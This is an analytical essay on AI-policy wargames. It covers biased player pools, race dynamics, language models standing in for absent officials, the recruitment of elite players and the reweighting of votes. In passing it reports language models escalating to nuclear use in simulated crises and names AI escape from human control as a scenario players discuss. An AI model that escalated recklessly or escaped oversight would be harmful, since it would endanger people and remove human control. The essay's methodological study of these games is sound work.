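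The behaviour of AI companies fits the model fairly well. The employees' letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes each company and country as being under intense competitive pressure, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no single company could credibly slow down on its own. But a company constrained only by competition should welcome rules that also bind its rivals. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), one critic, the New York assembly member Alex Bores, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to rules that would not bind competitors elsewhere, or it may be less constrained by competition than its endorsement of the letter suggests.

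In a game, trapped and cynical executives may both race, but they would respond differently if the organisers offered the teams an agreement with reliable inspections. A trapped executive would sign, because the inspections remove the reason for racing, while a cynical one would look for a way to cheat. Players who portray executives as cynics may therefore get the amount of racing right but be wrong about whether inspections would end it, which is the question a government is more likely to need answered.

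Who the players are could also change their incentives. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A real company would need to make a visible sacrifice for its promise to be credible. In a game, players may immediately believe such a promise from someone they know as an advocate of a pause, so the race may slow for a reason that would not exist among strangers.

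An AI company can have reasons to wait as well as to rush. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy AI. In the model, the advantage of being first can cause a race to the bottom, but firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments instead of running their own. A team playing a company would therefore be following its incentives as faithfully if it waited for a competitor's product to fail as if it rushed. Players who assume that AI companies race may never try waiting.

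The published accounts of Intelligence Rising and RAND's exercises do not compare safety-minded players with less worried players in the same positions, so nobody can tell how much of the racing in these games comes from the position and how much from the player. Organisers with only one pool of players can still test part of the claim that position drives racing. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, dividing the same money and chips among four companies instead of two should produce more racing, even among players who all dread the result.

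## Can language models stand in for absent officials?

If ministers and generals will not come to the game, an organiser can have a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, play them. The model receives a profile of the official, the briefing and a record of the game so far, and produces the official's next move. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program that runs entire games this way. Each player has a "persona", a short description of a point of view. The model also acts as moderator and turns the players' plans into an account of what happens next. The output is partly random, so repeated runs show a range of outcomes. A tabletop exercise that takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more takes Snow Globe less than a minute.

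Experiments on real officials usually have too few subjects, which would never be a problem with simulated officials. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes later work with the CIA, in which the team built personas of historical foreign leaders from public sources such as Wikipedia. Such personas contain what outsiders know about a leader. Human players often caricature people they know only from a distance, and a model that has learned from outsiders' writing may do the same.

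### The same crisis, played by experts and by models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. (The conference abstract gives an earlier total of 107 experts.) Each team advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice and that it had misfired, causing Chinese casualties. They then planned a response.

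Three OpenAI models, all long superseded, each played the same game 80 times. In every run, a single model wrote a discussion among six imaginary experts and chose the team's actions.

| Players | Actions with no significant difference from experts | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
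| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

Lamparth and colleagues see considerable overall agreement between the human and simulated teams. But with only 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a model could differ from the humans by 15 percentage points on an action that half the human teams choose and still count as matching.

The matched actions also differ greatly in importance. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, yet it was the most willing of the three models to fire on Chinese vessels. It became more willing when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were keener than the experts to use the AI weapon for targeting. However, all three models were more in favour than the experts of holding fire unless fired upon.

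The models did better on treatment effects. The experiment varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. Only the last significantly affected the choices of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. This is encouraging, but the agreement on accuracy and training is based on null results from a human sample that could detect only large effects.

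All three models also became more aggressive when they wrote longer discussions before deciding. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but took GPT-4o further from them. Someone without the experts' results could not have known which length to use.

### When every character acts alike

To replace a particular group of players, a model has to behave differently when its instructions describe different people. Lamparth and colleagues varied the imaginary experts' ages, genders and professional backgrounds, and found no significant change in any action. They still found none when they described everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or everyone as an "aggressive sociopath". The characters made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony", even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion.

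This failure, in which a model plays different roles as the same character, is a form of role collapse. It would defeat the purpose of simulating absent officials. If a simulated team of pacifists and a simulated team of sociopaths make the same choices, changing "student" to "minister" in the profile will not show how ministers differ from students.

Hogan and Brennen got a very different result in a game about two fictional countries with a disputed province. Armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs when both leaders were doves, four of 20 when one was a hawk, and 14 of 20 when both were hawks. In Snow Globe each leader is a separate player, whereas Lamparth's models wrote the parts for a whole team, which may have made it harder to keep the characters apart. Snow Globe's personas also prescribed behavior more directly. Doves were told to avoid war "at all costs", and hawks to pursue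 their goals even if that required starting a war. Following such instructions shows that a model can take direction, but not that it can accurately represent how hawkish any real leader is.

A model's own habits can also affect how it plays a persona. Brennan and colleagues surveyed the participants in a trial game to give each a personalised AI assistant, and were surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved. The small model they used, Mistral 7B, often favoured negotiation whatever its persona. They have found that larger models usually capture a persona's nuances better. In a later game with GPT-4o, assistants with personas such as "Pacifist" and "Aggressor" gave distinctive advice. Role collapse may therefore be partly a weakness of older and smaller models.

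A model that plays a distinctive character may still use information the character could not have. For example, a model playing a minister may react to a conversation in the enemy's capital because it was given the transcript. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models that anyone can download, and in most replies they used information their characters could not have perceived. Most of the proprietary models it tested used only what the character knew. An organiser can also withhold the transcript, which Snow Globe allows by giving each player a separate record of the game.

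### An average official, many times over

Newer models still differ a good deal from human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, the briefings from four crisis games that groups of American MBA students had played. Depending on the model, 25% to 54% of choices matched the students' in the first round, and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched 17% to 33% of the time, and the models did little better than that in the second round.

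That may not be as bad as it sounds, because the number of choices suggests that only one group of students played each role, and nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. The human players were students rather than officials, so the comparison tests only whether models can stand in for students playing those roles.

More generally, models tend to reproduce people's typical answer but not the variety in their answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models with people in a shopping survey. Several models correctly predicted which combinations of brand and promotion people would find more attractive, but the models' answers varied far less than people's. Better models may not fix this, since *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises research in which more capable models play more predictably. A group's overall result can hide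 this lack of variety. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated players reproduced how cooperation develops in a group but did not fully reproduce the distribution of individual behaviour.

The loss of variety matters a great deal in games that need unanimous agreement. In the earlier example of four teams, each leader favoured a pause with probability 0.6, and all four agreed to one in 13% of games. If a model played a typical leader in every team and favoured a pause 95% of the time, all four would agree in 81% of games.

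It can also distort treatment effects, which experiments with unrepresentative human players often estimate correctly. Suppose a provocation raises support for a blockade among ministers from 40% to 60%. A model that always gives the majority's answer would go from never choosing a blockade to always choosing one, an effect of 100 points instead of 20. If the provocation raised support from 60% to 80%, the same model would choose a blockade both times and show no effect. This is one reason to follow the advice in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) to use simulated subjects for exploration and human data to estimate the size of effects.

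Running the game more often doesn't help. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared samples of real and simulated people with the population they came from. As the samples grew, the error shrank towards zero for the real people but levelled off well above zero for the simulated ones. In one example about immigration, 30% of the simulated people answered "quite bad", compared with 15% of the real ones. Simulating a thousand cabinets would therefore give a result with a very small margin of error, but that result might still be far from the truth.

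### Where does the escalation come from?

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three leading models play the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected a similar result from their own game about two nuclear powers with a border dispute, but the AI players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

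League and Dawson therefore suspect that the escalation comes from the objectives a game sets. They read Payne as attributing it to the models themselves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts mostly in private, where models can't learn from them.

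The evidence does not yet settle this. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the type of move and whether players set their own goals. Payne suggests that training on human feedback makes models more prone to escalate, but in an earlier test of five models, the most escalatory was the only one without that training, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

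The answer matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the behaviour comes from the training texts, a simulated president will follow the published literature on nuclear strategy, and a more detailed profile may not help much. The organisers can change the behaviour by rewriting the brief if it comes from the stated objectives, but they need to know what the absent president would want.

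A game at George Mason University shows how much instructions can affect a model's play. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives in a crisis near Svalbard. The instructions included a penalty for escalation, and the simulated Russia never made a direct nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it too logical and measured. A reader who saw only Payne's game would get a very different idea of how AI players treat nuclear weapons from one who saw only Wolfe's, though the two games used different models and scenarios.

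### What simulated players are good for

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played only by models as wargames, because such games produce evidence about models, not people. They still see many uses for models in games with human players, such as writing scenarios, checking them for contradictions, preparing answers to questions players might ask, and suggesting how an adversary could respond. Organisers could use simulated runs to find obvious loopholes in a scenario before taking up a general's time.

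The other strong case for using language models is generating options, since the source of a useful idea need not resemble a minister. In the CIA's game, which had six human players, three-quarters of the participants said in a post-game survey that their AI assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. In Wolfe's game, the simulated Russia invented a legal justification for its presence in the disputed waters, and the attachés had to debate how to answer the baseless but plausible claim. This was good practice for them, whether or not the Russian government would have tried it. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* adds that cheaper games would let more people take part, including academics and concerned citizens, and so widen the range of ideas in foreign policy.

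League and Dawson also want language models in wargames because real leaders may soon take advice from such models. A model playing an AI adviser is close to playing itself, which largely removes the problem of representing someone absent, provided the organisers use the same model and instructions as the government would.

### Checking a simulated official against a real one

None of these uses requires a simulated minister to choose as a real minister would, but predicting ministers' choices does. Few studies have checked whether personas choose as the people they portray do, and the best evidence comes from legislators, whose votes are on public record. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had models play 710 members of the European Parliament in 47 votes from 2024. The models were given a profile of each member,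 with details such as name, age, country and party, and speeches from the debate with the names removed.

The best model scored 0.793 on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. Predicting a vote in favour every time would have scored 0.666, because about 77% of the real votes were in favour. So the profiles helped, but the model almost never predicted an abstention and was least accurate for groups at the edges of the political spectrum. Without a profile it voted for all but four of the proposals, which suggests that it was less accurate for members whose views were far from its default. Kreutner and colleagues chose these older models partly so that the results of the votes would not be in the training data.

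Other researchers have had to use substitutes for the real officials. Wolfe relied on the attachés and outside experts to judge whether the simulated Russia was realistic. Their judgement is useful, but experts can share a mistaken picture of a foreign government, and they would then judge a model realistic if it matched that picture.

Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, simulated 181 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. They estimated the executives' moral values from interviews, news articles and annual reports, then compared the simulated executives' moral judgements with those of participants in an earlier study. They found a fairly close match and took this as a sign that the method works. But the evidence on trust and bargaining suggests that real chief executives may judge differently from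 other people. If they do, a close match could mean that the simulations failed to capture what is distinctive about executives.

To show that a simulated defence minister chooses as real ones do, a researcher needs the choices of real defence ministers in similar situations. Organisers turned to simulation because they could not get those choices, so the test is circular. Researchers could instead test a model on past crises, but its training data may include how those crises ended. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened in the game.

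Kreutner and colleagues avoided that problem by using votes that took place after the model's training, but a method that works for votes may not work for crises. National party was the strongest predictor of how a member voted. Knowing a member's party helps predict their vote on driving licences, one of the 47 proposals, but parties have no established position on what to do in the first hour after an AI system escapes human control.

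## How can an unrepresentative player pool be corrected or allowed for?

The most direct remedy is to recruit the officials themselves, or people much closer to them than students are. Many officials agree to take part if researchers keep asking, although international relations scholars long treated experiments on foreign-policy elites as too costly or difficult, according to Dietrich and colleagues. *Surveying individual political elites* (Walgrave and Joly, 2018) describes an attempt to interview 811 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, including some ministers and party leaders. Nearly half (395) took part.

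The rate was 66% in Belgium, 39% in Israel and 27% in Canada. Belgium's was higher partly because more than half of its politicians had their mobile numbers in a public database, so the researchers could ring them directly. In Canada and Israel, they usually had to get past an assistant. The Belgian team sent each politician a personal letter, then telephoned up to seven times over two and a half months. A few politicians answered only after nine emails, and none of them seemed annoyed.

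Vis and Stolwijk (2021), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, compared 342 surveys of politicians and candidates from 30 years. Adjusted for country and survey project, response rates were 23 percentage points lower online and 21 points lower on paper than face to face. People usually play games in person too, but games may not benefit as much, because an interviewer can visit each politician at a convenient time, while a game needs a dozen people in one room on the same afternoon. If twelve officials have accepted and each has an 80% chance of turning up, all twelve will come only about 7% of the time, so organisers need reserves.

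Officials mostly want something useful in return for taking part. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *Elite Experiments*, quote one who asked, "if I participate, what can you do for me?" Many governments forbid their staff to accept payment, but a briefing on the results can be enough. When Linde and Vis tested members of the Dutch parliament, they let each member choose a charity to receive the money. Anonymity also helps, as does an obvious connection with the official's work. Two of Dietrich and colleagues' surveys had response rates of 53% and 85%. The main drawback is the time it takes: Hardt spent six months meeting 120 NATO officials one at a time.

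### Who says yes

The most powerful politicians are the hardest to recruit. In Walgrave and Joly's study, 70% of ordinary Belgian politicians took part, but only about 20 of the 57 party leaders, ministers and other top figures (35%) did. If half of those 20 favoured a policy, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. The team didn't approach Canada's federal ministers because an earlier round had shown that they would refuse.

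A low response rate doesn't always bias the results. Vis and Stolwijk cite an experiment on American state legislators in which about 30% answered by post and 10% online, and both samples were representative of the legislators as a whole. The bias depends on why people refuse. A minister who declines because of a committee meeting is probably much like those who accept, but one who declines because superintelligence sounds like science fiction would have played differently from them.

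The invitation can affect how representative the players are. An invitation to an exercise on "losing control of AI" will appeal most to officials who already fear that, whereas "a technology crisis" might also attract a finance minister who has never thought about it. The invitation should still be honest about what the players will do. It should also be short, because politicians tend to pass detailed requests to a specialist on their staff, who is likely to know and care more about AI than they do. The person who contacts them can also affect who comes. In an experiment reported in *Accessibility and Equity in the Research Process* (2025), elites were more likely to schedule an interview when a woman contacted them.

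Some elite groups can be sampled at random. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* used surveys of random samples of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Dietrich and colleagues are too pessimistic about such groups when they doubt that random sampling of elites is ever fully possible. They suggest asking participants to recommend others until the sample matches what is known about the whole group. But recommendations can produce a sample of similar people, as in Intelligence Rising, where word of mouth tended to bring in more of the same kind of player. Even a sample that matches a cabinet on age, sex and department can consist of friends who agree about AI.

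### The same game with different players

If real officials won't take part, organisers can at least test how much the choice of players matters. They can run the same scenario with several pools that are likely to disagree, such as AI safety researchers, retired officers and people who have run large businesses. If the pools race about equally often, the differences between them have little effect on racing. The result could still depend on something the pools share, such as not having to answer to voters afterwards.

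These comparisons need a lot of games. With 20 games per pool and racing in about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between two pools is about 31 points. Testing whether a change in conditions, such as the arrival of reliable inspections, has the same effect in both pools takes four times as many games for the same precision, because the organisers have to compare two differences instead of two levels.

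A cheaper method is to compare players within one pool according to what they believed before the game. Organisers can ask each player how likely an AI catastrophe is, how soon AGI will arrive and whether a rival government would keep an agreement. They should ask beforehand because playing can change people's minds, and games meant to raise awareness of AI risk are designed to change them. If a frightening scenario makes sceptics safety-minded, a questionnaire at the end will show that nearly everyone who voted for a pause was safety-minded, and the organisers may wrongly conclude that sceptics never vote for one. Ideally the questions would be worded exactly as in a survey of officials, so that the organisers can see how far their players' views differ from those of officials.

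Role-play doesn't necessarily reduce these differences. Dietrich and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Renshon and Kertzer in which ordinary citizens imagined themselves as leaders, and hawkish subjects became more hawkish while dovish ones became more dovish. Their views would have converged if role-play simply pulled everyone towards the same stereotype of a leader. A modest difference in outlook on the questionnaire could therefore grow during play.

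Organisers also need to decide who plays which role. If all the safety researchers play governments and all the engineers play companies, nobody can tell whether the companies raced because of their position or because engineers were playing them. Assigning roles at random within each type of player avoids this.

The mix within each team matters as well. Suppose that a fifth of real decision-makers and four-fifths of the players are safety-minded, that the rest are sceptics, and that each five-person cabinet is chosen at random. About 74% of the real cabinets would have at most one safety-minded member, but fewer than 1% of the teams in the game would. The organisers would almost never see the kind of cabinet they most wanted to know about. Putting one sceptic in every team makes this worse, even though it looks fair, because no team then has a sceptical majority. With only ten sceptics,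 it would be better to form two teams entirely of sceptics, or three with a majority of them, and fill the remaining places with safety-minded players.

### The size of an effect, or only its direction

How closely the players need to resemble decision-makers depends on what the organisers want to claim. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, distinguish between generalising the size of an effect and generalising only its sign (positive or negative). A government deciding whether to pay for an inspection system needs to know roughly how much inspections would reduce racing, but a researcher testing the theory that distrust drives racing may only need to know whether inspections reduce it.

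Generalising the size of an effect from one population to another requires the strong assumption that, after adjusting for measured characteristics, whatever still makes people more likely to take part is unrelated to how strongly they respond. Players and ministers could differ greatly in age without biasing the estimate, if young and old respond alike. A belief that AGI is near is a greater concern, because it may make people more likely to play and also change how they react to a warning.

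To find out whether an effect is positive or negative, Egami and Hartman propose deliberately including groups likely to respond differently, then assuming that the effect on the target population lies between the smallest and largest effects in those groups. Suppose a warning about a dangerous model raises support for a pause by 8 points among safety researchers, who had mostly decided already, by 15 among retired officers and by 25 among business people. If the effect on ministers is within that range, the warning makes them more cautious too, though the organisers can't say exactly how much. The argument fails if the effect on ministers is outside the range. They might, for example, treat the warning as a reason to seize the model before anyone else does, and the results from the three groups would not reveal this.

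Researchers also have to rule out chance. If the effect is significant in every group, no further correction is needed. Otherwise, Egami and Hartman use a test to estimate how many groups have a credibly positive effect. They illustrate it with three outcomes, and the arithmetic is the same for three pools of players. For example, the p-values might be 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06, where a lower value means the result is harder to explain by chance.

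- For an effect in at least one pool, multiply the smallest by three, which gives 0.03.
- For at least two pools, multiply the next by two, which gives 0.08.
- For all three, the largest stays at 0.06. But a claim about three pools can't be better supported than a claim about two, so it becomes 0.08.

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the organisers have shown an effect in only one pool, although two of the original results looked significant.

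Both methods deal with treatment effects. Applying a level, such as how often players race, to leaders requires the stronger assumption that leaders would race as often as players with the same views, whether safety-minded or sceptical.

### Reweighting the votes

Pollsters who interview too many graduates give each graduate's answer less weight, and organisers can do the same with overrepresented groups of players. For example, 50 people might play a game and vote on whether to pause AI development.

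| | Players | Voted to pause | Assumed share of real decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded | 40 | 28 (70%) | 20% |
| Others | 10 | 3 (30%) | 80% |
| All | 50 | 31 (62%) | 100% |

The raw result is a clear majority for a pause. But safety-minded people make up 80% of the players and, by assumption, only 20% of decision-makers. The corrected estimate uses the decision-makers' shares:

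0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

The majority has disappeared, and nobody has changed their vote.

The new figure is very uncertain because four-fifths of its weight comes from ten people. Three votes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Even if the 70% were exactly right, the estimate could therefore lie between about 19% and 66%, a range that includes the original 62%. The correction shows that the raw result can't be trusted, but not that decision-makers would vote against a pause.

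After reweighting, each of the ten other players counts 16 times as much as a safety-minded player, and the 50 players together give about as much information as 15 chosen at random from the real population. Recruiting differently would have helped more than any later calculation, since 25 players of each type would have cut the margin of error from 23 points to about 15. An organiser who expects to reweight should therefore focus on recruiting the people who are hardest to attract, even if that means turning some enthusiasts away.

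Reweighting works the same way for treatment effects. If safety-minded people make up 80% of players but only 20% of decision-makers, and a warning raises support for a pause by 10 points among them and 30 among everyone else, the average effect is 14 points for players and 26 for decision-makers. If the warning raises support by 20 points in both groups, the average is 20 whatever the mix, so no reweighting is needed.

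Some more elaborate methods estimate how likely each kind of person was to take part, and weight the players accordingly. Others estimate how each kind of person responds, then apply those estimates to the target population. Egami and Hartman recommend combining the two where possible, since the combined estimate is reliable in large samples if either model is right. But it needs the same assumption about unmeasured characteristics as the simpler methods, and 50 players don't provide much data for fitting a model.

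### When reweighting fails

The calculation treats the 50 votes as independent, but votes in a team game are not. If the players sat in ten teams of five and everyone always voted with their team, there would be only ten independent votes. With a moderate tendency to agree (a correlation of 0.5 between teammates), the 50 players would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones before any reweighting.

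A deeper problem is that reweighting changes how much each vote counts, but can't recover how somebody would have voted in different company. Perhaps the ten sceptics each sat with four safety-minded teammates, and three of them voted for a pause because their teammates persuaded them. In a cabinet made up mostly of sceptics, only 10% of the sceptics might have done so, and the corrected estimate would then be 22%, not 38%. Organisers can avoid this problem by taking a private vote before the discussion, but that vote won't capture the effect of discussion, which is one of the main reasons to run a game instead of a survey.

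The share of decision-makers who are safety-minded is also a guess. In the example, each extra 10 percentage points in that share add 4 points to the estimate, so a share of 5% gives 32% for a pause and a share of 50% gives 50%. Publishing that whole range would be more honest than publishing a single figure. Sometimes the range is enough to settle the question. If the 70% and 30% were accurate, decision-makers would vote for a pause only if more than half of them were safety-minded, and readers can judge whether that is plausible without knowing the exact share.

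Surveys of officials could narrow the range, but the available ones cover the wrong people. They cover local American officials, who don't sit in the cabinet, and the national security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, nearly all of whom had already worked on AI in some way.

Weighting cannot correct for decision-makers who have no counterpart among the players. The Canadian interviews, for example, could not be weighted to represent federal ministers, because nobody comparable was interviewed. Egami and Hartman make a similar point about elections. A researcher who runs an experiment across a whole state, with both safe and competitive districts, can adjust the results for a state with more competitive ones. If the experiment took place only in a safe district, the researcher has no data from competitive districts. Similarly, a pool that includes a few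 former politicians gives at least some idea of how people who have had to win elections behave, but if the pool contains only researchers, the organisers have to rely on assumptions.

The people who take part may also be unusual for their type. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Josh Clinton described how this contributed to the large errors in American polls in 2020. Democrats were more willing to be interviewed than Republicans, and especially than independents. The usual corrections couldn't fix this, because the partisans who answered differed from those in the same party who didn't. A game about AI probably has a worse version of this problem. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated but spends a Saturday playing a game about it is not a typical sceptic. Giving that person's vote 16 times the weight of another player's also multiplies the effect of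 anything unusual in their views by 16.

### When variety matters more

Many organisers would say that correcting for an unrepresentative player pool is misplaced effort, because they run games to find options nobody has thought of, or flaws in a plan, before a real crisis, rather than to predict what leaders will do. For that purpose, they need players who know different things, since a group that closely matched a cabinet would share its blind spots.

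A mixed group of players can be more likely to find all of a plan's problems than a group of one kind, as some invented figures show. Suppose a plan has one technical flaw and one legal obstacle. Each AI specialist has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw and a 5% chance of noticing the obstacle, and for each official the chances are reversed. Twelve specialists will almost certainly find the flaw, but they have only about a 45% chance of finding both problems, as do twelve officials. Six of each have about an 83% chance. This advantage does not depend on whether AI specialists make up half of any real cabinet.

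The argument supports using a mixed group, like most of those RAND assembled, but not a uniform one. Twelve safety researchers who have read the same papers are neither representative nor varied. They may list many ways an AI could escape but overlook that the treasury has no legal power to spend the money their plan requires.

Organisers of a game meant to generate ideas may also report that most teams chose to cooperate with China. How often teams chose an option depends on who played, whatever the game's purpose. The ideas also need a second test, because an option that appeals to experts may be one that no minister could defend in parliament. Former officials can often identify such options in a few minutes, so they are valuable as critics of the results even when they are too busy to play.

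### What to disclose about the players

Academic researchers are not strict about this either. Egami and Hartman found that only 11% of the experimental studies published in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019 formally analysed in the main text whether their findings would hold elsewhere. For a game, a page or so of plain facts would let readers do much of the work themselves:

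- how many people the organisers invited, where they found them, what the invitation told them and how many came
- which positions the players have held, and whether anyone played a job they had actually done
- what the players believed about the subject before the game, and how many already knew one another
- who sat in which team and role, and how the organisers decided this
- how strictly the brief asked players to imitate the person portrayed
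- how many separate games and teams there were, with the results broken down by type of player

The last item is the one most often missing from accounts of AI games, and without it nobody can reweight anything.

Full disclosure can conflict with promises of anonymity. In a survey of aid officials, Haley Swedlund had to promise not to identify the agencies they worked for, according to Dietrich and colleagues. In a game with a dozen players, the description "a former deputy secretary of the Treasury" may be enough to identify someone. Broad categories such as "has held a senior government post" usually protect people enough, and organisers can combine several games before they break down the results. They can also publish questionnaire answers as totals, such as 40 of 50 players being safety-minded, because readers don't need to know how each player answered.

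If an account gives none of this, a reader can still consider what kind of claim it makes. A new idea can be judged on its merits, whoever thought of it. A claim about what players usually did deserves more suspicion than one about how they reacted to a change. The reader can also consider who would have accepted the invitation. An afternoon game about superintelligence run by an AI safety group probably attracted people worried about superintelligence, while one hosted by a defence contractor may have attracted people who worry more about China.

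A reader can then ask which way the player pool would bias the result, and how much leaders would have to differ from the players to overturn it. If 62% of unidentified players voted for a pause, the majority disappears once leaders are 12 points less willing, and the difference in outlook between safety researchers and most other people could easily produce a gap that large. If only 20% of a pool that was probably safety-minded voted for a pause, the same bias strengthens the finding that support is low, unless the players were acting out a stereotype of reckless leaders. A reader would need to see the role brief to judge whether they were.
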